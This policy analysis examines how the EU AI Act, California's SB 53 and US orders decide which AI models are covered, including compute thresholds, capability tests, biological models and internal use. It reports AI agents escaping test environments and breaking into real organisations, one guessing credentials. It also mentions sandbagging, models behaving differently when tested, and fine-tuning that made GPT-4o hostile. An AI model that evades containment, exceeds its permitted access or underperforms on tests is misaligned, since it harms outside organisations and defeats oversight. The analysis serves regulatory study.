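California's SB 53 can look like a capability-based law because it defines "catastrophic risk" in terms of what a model might do. The definition covers a single incident in which a frontier model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, by:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
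- carrying out a cyber attack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

But compute, not this list, determines whom the law covers. A developer that trained a model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would have no duties under SB 53 even if tests showed that the model could guide someone through making a nerve agent. Using 2 × 10²⁶ operations would make it a frontier developer, whatever the tests showed. The list determines what a large developer, one that meets both the compute threshold and the revenue condition, must plan for. That developer must publish a framework explaining, among other things, which capability thresholds it uses, but the law lets it decide where to set them.

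### What goes wrong with capability tests

Benchmarks become less useful over time, sometimes within months of a regulator choosing them. Hobbhahn and colleagues included part of SWE-bench Verified in their 2025 basket of benchmarks. In February 2026 OpenAI said the benchmark had lost its value, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026). Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. Hobbhahn and colleagues had expected this kind of trouble and recommended revising the benchmarks, reference model and procedure every six months, possibly with private tests that developers can't train on.

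A benchmark can no longer identify "the most advanced" models once every leading model scores nearly 100%, so applying the EU's relative definition requires new, harder tests each time this happens. A threshold for a fixed danger can last longer. If every new model can break into all 100 simulated control systems, the test can't rank them, but it still correctly shows that they are all dangerous. Leaked answers are a problem for both kinds of threshold.

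Test results also depend on how hard the testers try. In the GLM-5.1 experiment, better tools and feedback alone raised the score by 13 percentage points, which can be enough to turn a fail into a pass. A developer may even aim for a low score, which is known as sandbagging, and Hobbhahn and colleagues list countermeasures against it. A high score is therefore good evidence that a model has an ability, but a low score may only mean that the testers didn't find a way to elicit it.

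A regulator can deal with much of this by specifying the tools, time and computing budget that testers must use, and by having someone other than the developer run the tests. It can also set the legal threshold well below the level it considers dangerous, as Google DeepMind does with its alert thresholds, though this means examining some harmless models. Models can sometimes recognise a test and behave differently during it, so evaluators should make tests resemble ordinary use and check the results against what happens after release.

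The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), criticising a proposed federal framework, pointed out that there are no agreed methods for evaluating loss of control, or even cyber and weapons capabilities. The proposal would have left a government body to develop them later, together with the companies it was going to assess. Some dangers are harder to test for than others. A hacking test has a clear result, because the model either gets into the system or doesn't, and testers can run it safely on a closed network. Nobody can ethically run a full biological weapons test, so testers rely on substitutes such as questions about laboratory methods. Loss of control is harder still to test for, because it depends on what a model would do as well as what it can do. A legislature could reasonably start with a cyber threshold and use broader criteria for the other dangers until the tests improve.

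Those broader criteria are also needed because a fixed list misses dangers that nobody put on it. The US order covers one danger and the EU's Code identifies four. A model that was very good at manipulating financial markets might fit none of the five descriptions. This is the best argument for the vague parts of the AI Act. The scientific panel can alert the Commission to a model for reasons that no benchmark covers, and a measure of general ability doesn't require anyone to predict the harm. A compute threshold doesn't either, and a law could keep one as a backstop while tests identify the known dangers.

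The US approach adds the problem of secrecy. The law firm Ropes & Gray warns that developers may not know in advance whether their models meet the NSA's threshold, and that the public will have no chance to comment on the criteria. The government has some good reasons for secrecy. A published hacking test would show attackers which weaknesses worry the NSA most, and developers could train their models to score just below the threshold. A developer can ask whether its model qualifies, but only once there is a model to discuss, by which time it may have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on training.

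Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* proposes keeping the detailed tests classified while publishing a simpler screen, based on compute or capability, that developers could use to tell whether to expect a review. This would solve most of the problem, since knowing that a review is coming matters more to a company than knowing what the tests contain.

Publishing a screen would not reveal whether the NSA had made a mistake in the secret part. Mingyan Liu's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) objects that the same agency sets the standard and decides who meets it. Liu would have the assessments checked by federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which have secure facilities and don't depend on AI developers for money. The agencies would still make the final decision. Liu accepts that this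 would take extra time and resources. The extra effort seems worthwhile if Congress ever makes the scheme compulsory, because a court could then have to decide whether a company broke a rule that neither the company nor the public had been allowed to read.

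## Specialised models with dangerous capabilities

A capability threshold could apply to any model that meets it, but most frontier laws are limited to general models. The EU's systemic-risk rules cover only general-purpose models, and the three US state laws cover only foundation models. Their drafters assumed that dangerous models would be general.

For most software the assumption is reasonable. A chess program can only play chess, and lending law can cover a program that scores loan applications. The assumption is weakest when a model's single field is itself dangerous, and biology is the main example.

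### What a biological model takes in and produces

A genome model learns from DNA, represented as a long string of the letters A, C, G and T. It is trained to predict the next letter, which *Genomic language models could transform medicine but not yet* compares to the way a chatbot model learns to predict the next word.

The trained model can continue a sequence or rate how likely it is. Evolution tends to remove harmful mutations, so a change that makes a sequence look much less likely often damages the organism. In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues used a model called Evo 2 to predict which variants of BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer, are harmful, without having trained it for that task. Evo 2 can also write new sequences as long as a yeast chromosome.

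Protein models work with strings of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. AlphaFold 2 predicts the three-dimensional shape a string will fold into. ESM3, from the company EvolutionaryScale, handles a protein's sequence, shape and function together. The user supplies what is known, such as part of the sequence and a few keywords about function, and the model fills in the rest. Researchers can use it to design proteins that don't exist in nature, including parts of vaccines and treatments.

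### Evo 2 under the existing thresholds

The Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California, released Evo 2 in February 2025. The larger version has 40.3 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion tokens, each a single letter of DNA. At the usual estimate of 6 FLOP per parameter per token, training took about 2.25 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly two-thirds of DeepSeek V3's total.

| Test | Threshold (FLOP) | Evo 2's compute | Does it cover Evo 2? |
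|---|---|---|---|
| EU criterion for general-purpose models | 10²³, plus language, or images or video from text | 22 times the threshold | Probably not, because it produces DNA |
| EU presumption of systemic risk | 10²⁵, general-purpose models only | Less than a quarter | No |
| California, New York and Illinois | 10²⁶, foundation models only | About 2% | No |
| 2023 US order, biological models | 10²³, trained mainly on biological sequences | 22 times the threshold | It would have, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |

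The US order set its biological threshold a thousand times below its main one because biological models are much smaller than chatbots. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* found that one model, the Chinese protein model xTrimoPGLM-100B, already exceeded the threshold, with about 6 × 10²³ operations used in training. More than a dozen others were within a factor of ten of it. The compute used to train biological models had been growing eight- to tenfold a year. Growth among the largest models has apparently slowed since, as Evo 2 used less than four times as much compute as xTrimoPGLM-100B, which finished training in June 2023.

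Epoch AI also noticed a gap in the wording. The lower threshold applied only to models trained "primarily" on biological sequences. Training a language model with 10²⁵ FLOP typically takes about ten trillion tokens, and its developer could include all of the roughly seven billion known protein sequences without making them the majority of the training data. Such a model might be better at biology than a smaller specialised one, yet the order would not have required a report on it.

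A more basic problem is that compute is a poor guide to which organisms a model works well on. Brixi and colleagues left the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (animals, plants, fungi and the like) out of Evo 2's training data, so that it would not help anyone design human viruses. The model's ratings of proteins from human viruses showed no correlation with how well those proteins work, and when testers tried to make it write such proteins, the results were effectively random. The US order would have covered Evo 2 because of its size, but it would have missed a model a hundredth as large, even one trained on exactly the data that Evo 2 
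lacked. Brixi and colleagues warn that further training could undo the effect of leaving that data out.

*The time window before biological AI spreads* concludes that the make-up of the data shapes what a model can do, and that outsiders cannot easily judge models trained on secret data. By contrast, *AI and biosecurity* (2024) proposed oversight for only a narrow set of advanced biological models and gave 10²⁶ operations as an example of a suitable compute threshold. Evo 2 is far below that. A definition based on the kind of data would be harder to check than one based on compute, but it would track the danger much more closely.

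Some dangerous specialised models are too small to reach any plausible compute threshold. In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues reported that a drug-discovery model had generated 40,000 probably toxic molecules in under six hours, including known nerve agents. The team made none of the molecules, and turning such a list into a weapon would take much more work.

### How worrying the current models are

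The evidence is thin, and specialists disagree. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) reviewed the existing studies and found that they did not suggest an immediate risk from biological tools or language models. It also called much of the research speculative or methodologically weak, so the finding was not strong evidence of safety.

Capabilities have advanced since that review. In September 2025, researchers at Arc and Stanford reported that they had used Evo models to design complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, not people. Sixteen of the designs worked in the laboratory. In August 2026, Pappas reported in Scientific American that such research is moving faster than the rules for it (*Scientists are using AI to design new viruses. What could go wrong?*).

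In the broadest assessment, the research organisation RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience rated 57 leading biological tools individually. According to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, they rated 13 "Red", meaning high concern, and 15 "Amber", meaning that the tool should be reviewed case by case. The other 29 got neither rating. A law covering every biological model would therefore cover far too many, while current laws on frontier AI probably miss most or all of the 13 Red tools. RAND is now building a public site to track new tools as they appear.

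Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, examined the seven steps of a biological attack, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judged that ESM3 could make four of them easier. They based these judgments on the model's documentation, not on measurements. They acknowledge that their scheme groups the practical obstacles, such as getting materials and avoiding detection, into a single step.

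The main question for policy is how much a model adds to what an attacker could already do. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) still treats this as unresolved for openly released models, because published sequences and ordinary search tools are available to everyone. It also warns that indiscriminate restrictions would slow work on vaccines, diagnostics and the detection of new pathogens, all of which protect people against the same threat.

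### Proposals for covering them

In the EU, the obstacle is the Commission's criterion for general-purpose models, which requires language or pictures as output. Hopkins (2025) suggests in *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe's AI Law* that the Commission could count protein sequences as a language. This reading seems too broad. Qureshi and colleagues conclude from the Commission's reasons for singling out language that the Commission meant human language.

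Hopkins also suggests using the exception for models that fail the criterion but are unusually broad. ESM3 can design proteins, predict their shapes and work out their functions, and the Act does not specify whether breadth within one field is enough. ESM3 also has more than a billion parameters, the figure in Recital 98. However, the Commission's list of narrow models includes those built for "modelling weather patterns or physical systems".

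Even if a protein model counted as general-purpose, it might not be classified as posing systemic risk. That classification requires capabilities that match those of the most advanced general-purpose models, or an equivalent impact. ESM3 is probably better than any chatbot at designing proteins and worse at nearly everything else, so it is unclear whether its capabilities match. The annex that guides the Commission's decision lists biological sequences among the types of input and output. Legislators evidently had such models in mind, but the annex applies only to models that already count as general-purpose.

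Qureshi and colleagues consider an amendment that would let the Commission designate a model under the annex whether or not it is general-purpose. Because amending the Act takes a long time, they prefer that the Commission designate ESM3 now and revise its guidelines. The amendment still looks like the better solution, because it would let officials assess whether a protein model is dangerous without first stretching the definition of "general-purpose" to cover it.

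Their analysis also seems to misstate the training compute of the smallest ESM3, which anyone can download. They report 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but Brixi and colleagues list that figure for the largest version, which has 98 billion parameters. The smallest has 1.4 billion, and a single pass through 771 billion tokens would take only about 6.5 × 10²¹ FLOP. It would have to train on the data about 165 times to reach the reported figure. If the Commission dropped only the language requirement, the version that is easiest to obtain would probably still be below 10²³ FLOP.

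Other proposals would limit who may use a tool. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, would sort tools into risk levels and verify that users of the riskier ones are legitimate. EBRC's *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools* (2025), from a consortium of engineering biologists, had already argued that managed access would be too expensive for the academic groups that make many of these tools and would hinder anyone trying to improve them. It concluded that managed access was probably not the right measure for the tools then available.

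The two positions differ less than they seem to if controls apply only to a few tools, as RAND's ratings suggest they could. Some companies already keep their models on their own servers and sell access through a website or an API, according to NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026). A university laboratory would probably need public money to do the same.

### What became of "specific narrow AI"

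Governments once included specialised models in a definition of frontier AI. Before the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the British government defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models, according to Out-Law News. The declaration that 28 countries and the EU signed at the summit added "relevant specific narrow AI that could exhibit capabilities that cause harm".

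The addition had little effect on later texts. In May 2024, companies at the follow-up summit in Seoul signed safety commitments that define frontier AI as general-purpose models or systems. The International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at Bletchley, also covers only general-purpose AI. The AI Act and the state laws did the same, and the US order's biological threshold ended when the order was revoked. One reason may be that drafters could not tell from the word "relevant" which narrow systems the declaration meant.

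The clearest exception is President Trump's June 2026 order on cyber capabilities. A specialised hacking model could in principle qualify under it, but a specialised biological model could not.

### General models in narrow products

The reverse case is a general model inside a narrow product, such as a chatbot model that a bank has fine-tuned to score loans. Staff type an applicant's details into a form and get a number back, but anyone who gains direct access to the model can probably still use it to write software and answer chemistry questions. Very heavy retraining might erase some of those abilities, though a regulator should ask for tests before accepting that it has.

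Training a model on one task can also change its behaviour on others. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model could still discuss any subject, but about a fifth of its answers to a selection of questions unrelated to code were now hostile or harmful, including claims that AI should enslave people. A safety check limited to the new task would not have found this.

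The EU mostly handles adapted models sensibly. The original developer keeps its duties, and a bank that adapts a model for credit scoring has to meet the high-risk rules for that use. According to the European Commission, a company that changes a model enough to become a provider has to document only its own changes and new training data.

Google built C2S-Scale, a model of how individual cells behave, on Gemma 2, a general language model with 27 billion parameters trained on 13 trillion tokens. Training Gemma 2 took about 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, almost the same as Evo 2. Gemma 2 meets the EU's criterion because it produces text, which Evo 2 does not do. C2S-Scale and Evo 2 therefore have different legal positions, despite their similar compute and uses in biology, because C2S-Scale was built on a language model.

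A general model can also operate a specialised tool without retraining. Many biological tools are hard to use because the user must choose the right one, prepare the data and interpret technical output. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agents built on language models and found that they could take the first steps in choosing and running such tools. It did not show that an agent could design a weapon, and it recommended testing design abilities next.

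Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) argues that combining AI agents with biological tools can create risks that don't appear when evaluators test either one alone. An agent may let a novice use a tool that previously needed an expert, and may help an expert do more. The paper adds that safeguards inside the tools are unlikely to be enough, because agents may ignore or disable them. It recommends testing agents and tools together, and keeping other barriers such as screening orders for synthetic DNA.

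EU law could cover some of these combinations through the agent's developer, who must assess biological risk if the model has systemic risk. But GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* points out that developers have wide discretion over their methods, so results are hard to compare. Developers have also paid less consistent attention to special access programmes, in which a model's risks may be quite different from those of the public version. These duties don't apply if an expert runs a biological tool without an agent.

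"Narrow" can therefore describe a model, a product or a use, and a law has to specify which. The bank's scorer is a narrow product built on a general model. A translator who uses a chatbot only for contracts has a narrow use for a general product. Evo 2 is a narrow model compared with the models behind both, though biologists use it for many things. To assess a danger such as help with making a weapon, a regulator needs to know what the model can do and which tools it can use.

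### Permitting narrow AI and restricting the rest

Some researchers rely on the distinction much more heavily, treating narrow AI as the safe alternative to AGI. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, set out one version of this view in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He expected advanced AI to consist of many services, each with a bounded task, such as translating, designing a circuit or training another service. Together the services could do whatever an AGI could, but no single system would need broad goals of its own, and people would decide how to combine the services.

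Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, proposes a legal boundary in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He argues that the main danger comes from systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. AlphaFold is highly capable but neither general nor autonomous, and a self-driving car is autonomous but can only drive. Aguirre would put the heaviest liability on systems that have all three properties, regulate the others according to their risk and use, and cap training compute at 10²⁷ FLOP. In October 2025, his institute organised a public statement that welcomed AI tools but called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is strong public support and a scientific consensus that it is safe.

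These proposals are strongest against loss of control. A protein model has no plans and takes no actions, so nobody has to worry that it will evade its operators. AlphaFold also shows that a society could restrict general AI and still get important science from specialised systems. But neither point helps with deliberate misuse, in which a person supplies the plan and needs only the dangerous skill from the model. Evo 2 used less than 1/400 of the compute that Aguirre's cap allows, so his rules for risk and use would have to cover dangerous biological models.

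Combining narrow systems causes a different difficulty, because testing each one separately would not reveal what they could do together. In a harmless demonstration by Brixi and colleagues, Evo 2 generated short pieces of DNA, two other models predicted how a cell would package them, and software kept the best pieces. According to those predictions, the finished DNA spelled "EVO2" in Morse code, which Evo 2 could not have arranged by itself. Drexler's services would work together in a similar way on a far larger scale.

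Companies also face commercial pressure to turn tools into agents. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the writer Gwern Branwen argued that a system that acts for itself will usually outperform one that waits for a person to approve each step, because it is faster and can choose what to learn from. Developments since then mostly support him. Companies sell AI as separate services for coding, research and customer support, much as Drexler expected, but many of these services run on the same few general models. More and more of the services also act as agents.

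If a law permitted narrow AI and officials looked only at the product, a company could put a form in front of a general model and call the result narrow. Officials would need to test the model without the form and find out which other systems it could operate.

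## Release, internal use and company size as conditions of coverage

A model can exceed every compute and capability threshold in a law and still not be covered, because the law also specifies when its duties begin and who owes them. Timing matters because an AI company usually has a model well before its customers do. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, notes that GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its release.

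### When a model is "on the market"

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models fall on the provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever that provider is based. "Placing on the market" means making the model available there for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, even free of charge. The European Commission (2025) gives examples of how a model can be made available, including as a download, through an API, in a chatbot or as a copy on a customer's own servers.

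The last example on its list is a model with no outside users. Such a model still counts as placed on the market if a company uses it for internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. An insurer that trained its own general-purpose model and used it to settle claims would therefore be a provider, but a company whose model only summarised staff meetings probably would not.

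Three exclusions protect research. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The other two are in Article 2, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces:

- Article 2(6) exempts models and systems that someone has developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development.
- Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development activity before a model or system reaches the market or goes into service. It does not exempt testing in real-world conditions.

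### Two readings of internal use

Suppose a company gives its best model yet only to its own researchers, who let it write code and run experiments for the next model. Pistillo describes the worry that such a model could speed up the development of its successors until people can no longer check the results. The EU's Code of Practice lists the ability to automate AI research among the sources of systemic risk. But the EU's AI Act does not explicitly cover models that a company uses only internally, and lawyers disagree about whether it would cover this one.

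On the narrow reading, the Act does not cover a general-purpose model that stays inside the company. Article 2 covers anyone who places an AI system on the market or "puts it into service", which includes supplying it for one's own use. For general-purpose models, the article mentions only placing on the market. The narrow reading assumes that the drafters left out "puts it into service" on purpose. Recital 97 supports this reading by stating that the duties for models should apply once a model is on the market.

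Pistillo prefers a broader reading, which takes several steps:

1. To do useful work inside a company, a model needs tools and permissions, such as access to code and chips. A model combined with these is an AI system.
2. By letting its staff use that system, the company puts it into service for its own use.
3. Under another sentence of Recital 97, a model counts as placed on the market once its provider has built it into a system and put that system into service.
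4. The exclusion for testing no longer helps, because it ends when the system goes into service.
5. The exclusion for science does not help either, because the company did not develop the model solely for science.

The fifth step depends on what counts as scientific research. Recital 25 separates it from "product-oriented" research, but the Act defines neither, so Pistillo borrows a distinction from the EU's chemicals law. That law limits scientific research to controlled conditions and less than a tonne of a substance a year, while product research can go as far as full-scale production. By analogy, a small model that researchers train to study deception would count as scientific research, but a company's leading model used to develop its next product would not. He admits that scale is an uncertain guide, since some pure science, such as the Large Hadron Collider, is enormous.

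He also argues that the narrow reading has a perverse result, because an internal system built on a weak, specialised model would be covered as a system, while one built on the company's most capable general model might not be.

The first two steps are convincing, but the third is weaker than Pistillo acknowledges. Recital 97 also states that the duties for models should "in any case" not apply to purely internal processes that are inessential to a product or service and don't affect anyone's rights. That sentence, which he quotes only in a footnote, suggests a middle position in which internal use counts when the company's products depend on it, much as in the Commission's example.

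That position is hard to apply to AI research. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a coding agent built on Gemini models, made the company's data centres more efficient and improved the training of those models. Google could have sold its products without AlphaEvolve, so a lawyer could argue that it was inessential. That argument gets weaker as companies give more of their development work to AI.

The Act covers a system put into service for a company's own use "in the Union", so it is unclear whether it applies when the researchers are all in San Francisco. Pistillo thinks that giving staff in an EU office access to the system, or using its output in the EU, could be enough, but no court has ruled on this. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, sensibly warns companies not to assume that a model is out of scope because it stays in-house.

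### The July 2026 incidents and the Commission's questions

The dispute gained a real example in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. In its technical report, which Andrš quotes, OpenAI found that an "internal-only research model" had the "broadest confirmed role". Anthropic reported that Claude had attacked three organisations during tests. According to Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, Google disclosed in September that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems after guessing credentials that it took to be part of the exercise.

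OpenAI and Anthropic gave the AI Office some documents voluntarily. The Office found them insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, did not name the recipients. She described questions about security, outside evaluation, how companies monitor the use of their models, and whether the models run in environments they cannot break out of.

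On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission had also asked whether the agents had breached any organisations in the EU.

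The companies' best defence is Article 2(8), since the incidents happened during tests. The Commission could answer that the agents ended up in the real world and that the article's exemption doesn't cover real-world testing. But in the Act, that term means testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. An accidental escape fits that meaning badly, because the companies had meant to keep their agents contained.

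The European Commission has a better argument if the model under test is related to one already on sale. A provider of a model with systemic risk must assess and reduce that risk throughout the model's lifecycle. In its guidelines, the Commission starts the lifecycle at the main pre-training run and treats everything the provider later develops from that run as one model. If OpenAI's research model came from the same run as a product, its testing would arguably be part of the product's lifecycle. If it came from a separate run and OpenAI never releases it, the Commission would need something like Pistillo's reading to cover the testing.

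It seems strange for so much to depend on a model's lineage. Hugging Face suffered the same break-in whatever that lineage was, and a model under test is the one its developer understands least.

### California's rule on internal use

California avoids this argument because SB 53 classifies a model by its training, whether or not anyone outside the company can use it. A large frontier developer must assess and manage catastrophic risk from the "internal use" of its frontier models. Pistillo contrasts this provision with the EU's less explicit text. The developer must describe its approach in its published framework and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments. It has to publish a transparency report on a model only when it releases that model.

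This is clearer than the EU's text, but it covers fewer models. If most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, as Sam McCandlish said, a similar model that the company used only internally would fall outside the internal-use duty. The developer also carries out the assessment, so a company that misjudges its own test environment may report that the environment is secure.

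### Changing someone else's model

The AI Act doesn't specify how much a company must change a model to become the provider of a new one. The Commission's basic test is whether the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. A small company can't easily judge that, so the guidelines offer an indicator based on whether the change used more than one-third of the original model's training compute.

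Take a model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 12 trillion tokens:

- Original training: 6 × (100 × 10⁹) × (12 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP
- One-third of that: 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or further training on four trillion tokens
- A hospital group's fine-tuning on 50 billion tokens of medical text: 6 × (100 × 10⁹) × (50 × 10⁹) = 3 × 10²² FLOP

The hospital group has used about 0.4% of the original compute, so it doesn't become the model's provider. The European Commission set the limit as a fraction of the original compute rather than a fixed amount because training a larger model on the same data takes more compute. A fixed limit would treat two companies differently for further training models of different sizes on the same data.

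Crossing the limit matters most if the original model has systemic risk, because the modified model inherits that status and the company must notify the Commission and take on the systemic-risk duties. A business that only builds a model into its own product is unlikely to have any of the duties that apply to models, according to the law firm Slaughter and May.

The Commission accepts that few modifications currently use a third of the original model's training compute. A much lower limit would burden thousands of businesses that adjust a chatbot's tone or teach it their product names, but the current one is a poor guide to how much a model has changed. DeepSeek turned V3 into the reasoning model R1 for about 5% of V3's reported training cost. Another company doing the same work would probably have stayed far below the limit while producing a rival to OpenAI's o1. Jan Betley's team used only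 6,000 training examples to make GPT-4o hostile on subjects unrelated to those examples.

The Commission could still rely on the basic test in such cases, because the fraction is only indicative. But it would first have to find out about the modification, and a company below a third has little reason to report one. The guidelines also do not explain what happens if three companies in turn each add 20% of the original compute, which keeps each company below a third but brings the total to 60%.

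### The $500 million test

Duties under the state laws depend on the developer as well as the model. California, New York and Illinois reserve their strictest duties for large frontier developers, which have trained a frontier model and have annual revenue above $500 million. In California, the figure is gross revenue for the previous calendar year and includes the company's affiliates. A smaller frontier developer still has to report critical safety incidents and publish a transparency report when it releases a model, but it doesn't have to publish a safety framework or assess its internal use.

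A revenue test exempts companies that can't afford a compliance department, and an accountant can check it. But revenue is a weak proxy for danger. A start-up with $3 billion from investors can train a frontier model and hire hundreds of researchers before it has any revenue.

The test also lags behind a company's growth. A company with revenue of $100 million in 2026 and $2 billion in 2027 would not count as a large developer until January 2028. Such growth is unusual in most industries, but AI companies can gain customers very quickly after releasing one good model.

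Including affiliates when measuring a company's size stops a large company from avoiding coverage by moving its best model into a subsidiary with no sales. Researchers who leave to found an independent company could still train a similar model without being covered.

The EU's rules set no minimum turnover for coverage. A provider's turnover matters mainly for fines, which can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a start-up with an annual turnover of €10 million, the maximum fine would be €15 million.

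California may reconsider which companies SB 53 covers. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the law, lists this among the early choices that will shape how the state manages AI risk for years.

### Regulating companies instead of models

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), by the policy analyst Dean Ball and the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan, proposes making the company the main subject of regulation. Duties would depend on features of the developer, such as how much it spends on AI research and development, more than on the properties of any one model. Such a law would cover OpenAI, which Ball has since joined. It would probably also cover the start-up with no customers, because the start-up spends heavily on research.

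They argue that much of the risk comes from what a company does as a whole. Thieves can steal a model's parameters or the research methods behind it, and staff can give an unreleased model too much access. Good security and sensible management reduce these risks for every model the company has. Bank supervisors similarly check a bank's capital and its managers rather than approving each loan.

The July incidents support this argument. Several companies failed to contain agents during tests, because of flaws in the test environments as much as in the models. An inspector with authority over a company's laboratories wouldn't need to establish whether a model was on the market or which pre-training run it came from.

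Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that models change too fast to be a stable target for regulation. A developer may fine-tune a model every few weeks, give it new tools or let it reason for longer. After each change, it is unclear whether it is still the same model, but the company remains the same legal person. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends the state laws on related grounds, arguing that mandatory transparency suits a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

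The main objection to a spending threshold is that small organisations can produce dangerous models. DeepSeek trained V3 cheaply, and a non-profit made Evo 2. A threshold high enough to cover only the leading companies would miss many of the biological tools that RAND rated as high concern. A threshold low enough to include university laboratories would defeat the purpose of focusing on a few large firms.

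Once a company releases an open model by publishing its parameters, anyone can download them, remove the safeguards and run the result. A regulator can make the company test the model before publishing it, but has no similar power over the thousands of people who have a copy. Setting up an independent spin-off is a less effective way to avoid a spending test than a revenue test, since the new company has to spend money to train a large model. It can still avoid the spending test if it can copy an existing model cheaply.

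Company-based rules therefore seem best suited to duties about conduct, such as security, the containment of tests and the use of unreleased models, and much less suited to finding every model that could help someone make a weapon. California combines company-based and model-based rules by applying its strictest duties only to companies that both train a frontier model and pass the revenue test. This keeps the number of covered companies small, but a developer can avoid those duties by missing just one of the two conditions.

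### One model, three owners

Suppose a large company, a start-up and a university each train an identical general-purpose model with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is above the compute thresholds of both the EU and California. The large company has revenue of $10 billion, the start-up has revenue of $20 million, and the university built its model purely for scientific research.

| Owner | What it does with the model | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
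|---|---|---|---|
| Large company | Sells access | All duties, including those for systemic risk | All duties |
| Large company | Keeps it for its own researchers | Disputed | Framework and internal-use assessment, but no transparency report yet |
| Start-up | Sells access | Same as the large company | Transparency and incident reports, but no framework |
| Start-up | Keeps it for its own researchers | Disputed | Incident reports, but no internal-use assessment |
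| University | Keeps it for scientific research | Probably exempt | Depends on its revenue |
| University | Publishes the parameters | Probably all duties, including those for systemic risk | Transparency and incident reports, and more if its revenue is above $500 million |

The university's position is the least certain. The university might argue that publishing a model for free is not a commercial activity, but under EU guidance on product law, non-profit organisations can carry out commercial activities, depending on factors such as how regularly they supply a product. An open-source licence would not help, because the exemption for open models excludes those with systemic risk. In California, a large university with a teaching hospital could have gross revenue above $500 million and count as a large frontier developer without selling any AI.

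Even with a smaller model, a university that tried to prevent misuse by limiting its licence to non-commercial research would lose the exemption from some of the basic duties, because the European Commission does not accept such a licence as open-source. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) argues more generally that the Act often fails to account for how AI researchers work.

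Coverage changes again if the start-up and the university receive copies of the large company's model instead of training their own. Neither would then be a frontier developer under California law, because neither trained the model. In the EU, they would normally become providers only if they modified the model using more than about 6.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP and placed the result on the market. A thief could steal the parameters from any of the three, but only the large company would be subject to the EU's duty to protect them.

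## How legal definitions are kept up to date

The EU's legislators agreed on a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in December 2023, and it is still in force three years later. A legislature that expects its definition to become outdated can define the covered models by comparison with the best ones, so that the boundary moves without a new decision, or it can give someone the power to change the definition.

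### From dangerous models to the most advanced ones

"Frontier AI" became a common policy term in 2023. That July, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) used it for foundation models so advanced that they "could possess dangerous capabilities" and seriously threaten the public. The paper's contributors came from universities, think tanks and companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft.

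Whether a model meets this definition doesn't depend on how many better models exist. The word "could" is there because a developer has to take precautions before anyone knows what a new model can do. Anderljung and colleagues left out narrow models, even dangerous ones, because they thought more targeted laws would suit those models better.

Some contributors preferred a definition based on novelty. It would cover attempts to develop new and broad abilities, for example by training a model with more compute than any model already in use. A regulator could then tell which projects were covered without first judging how dangerous they were.

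Governments have also defined advanced AI by comparing models with the most advanced ones available. In October 2023, before the Bletchley Park summit, the British government defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". EU negotiators reached a deal on the AI Act two months later. Article 3(64) of the Act similarly defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced models.

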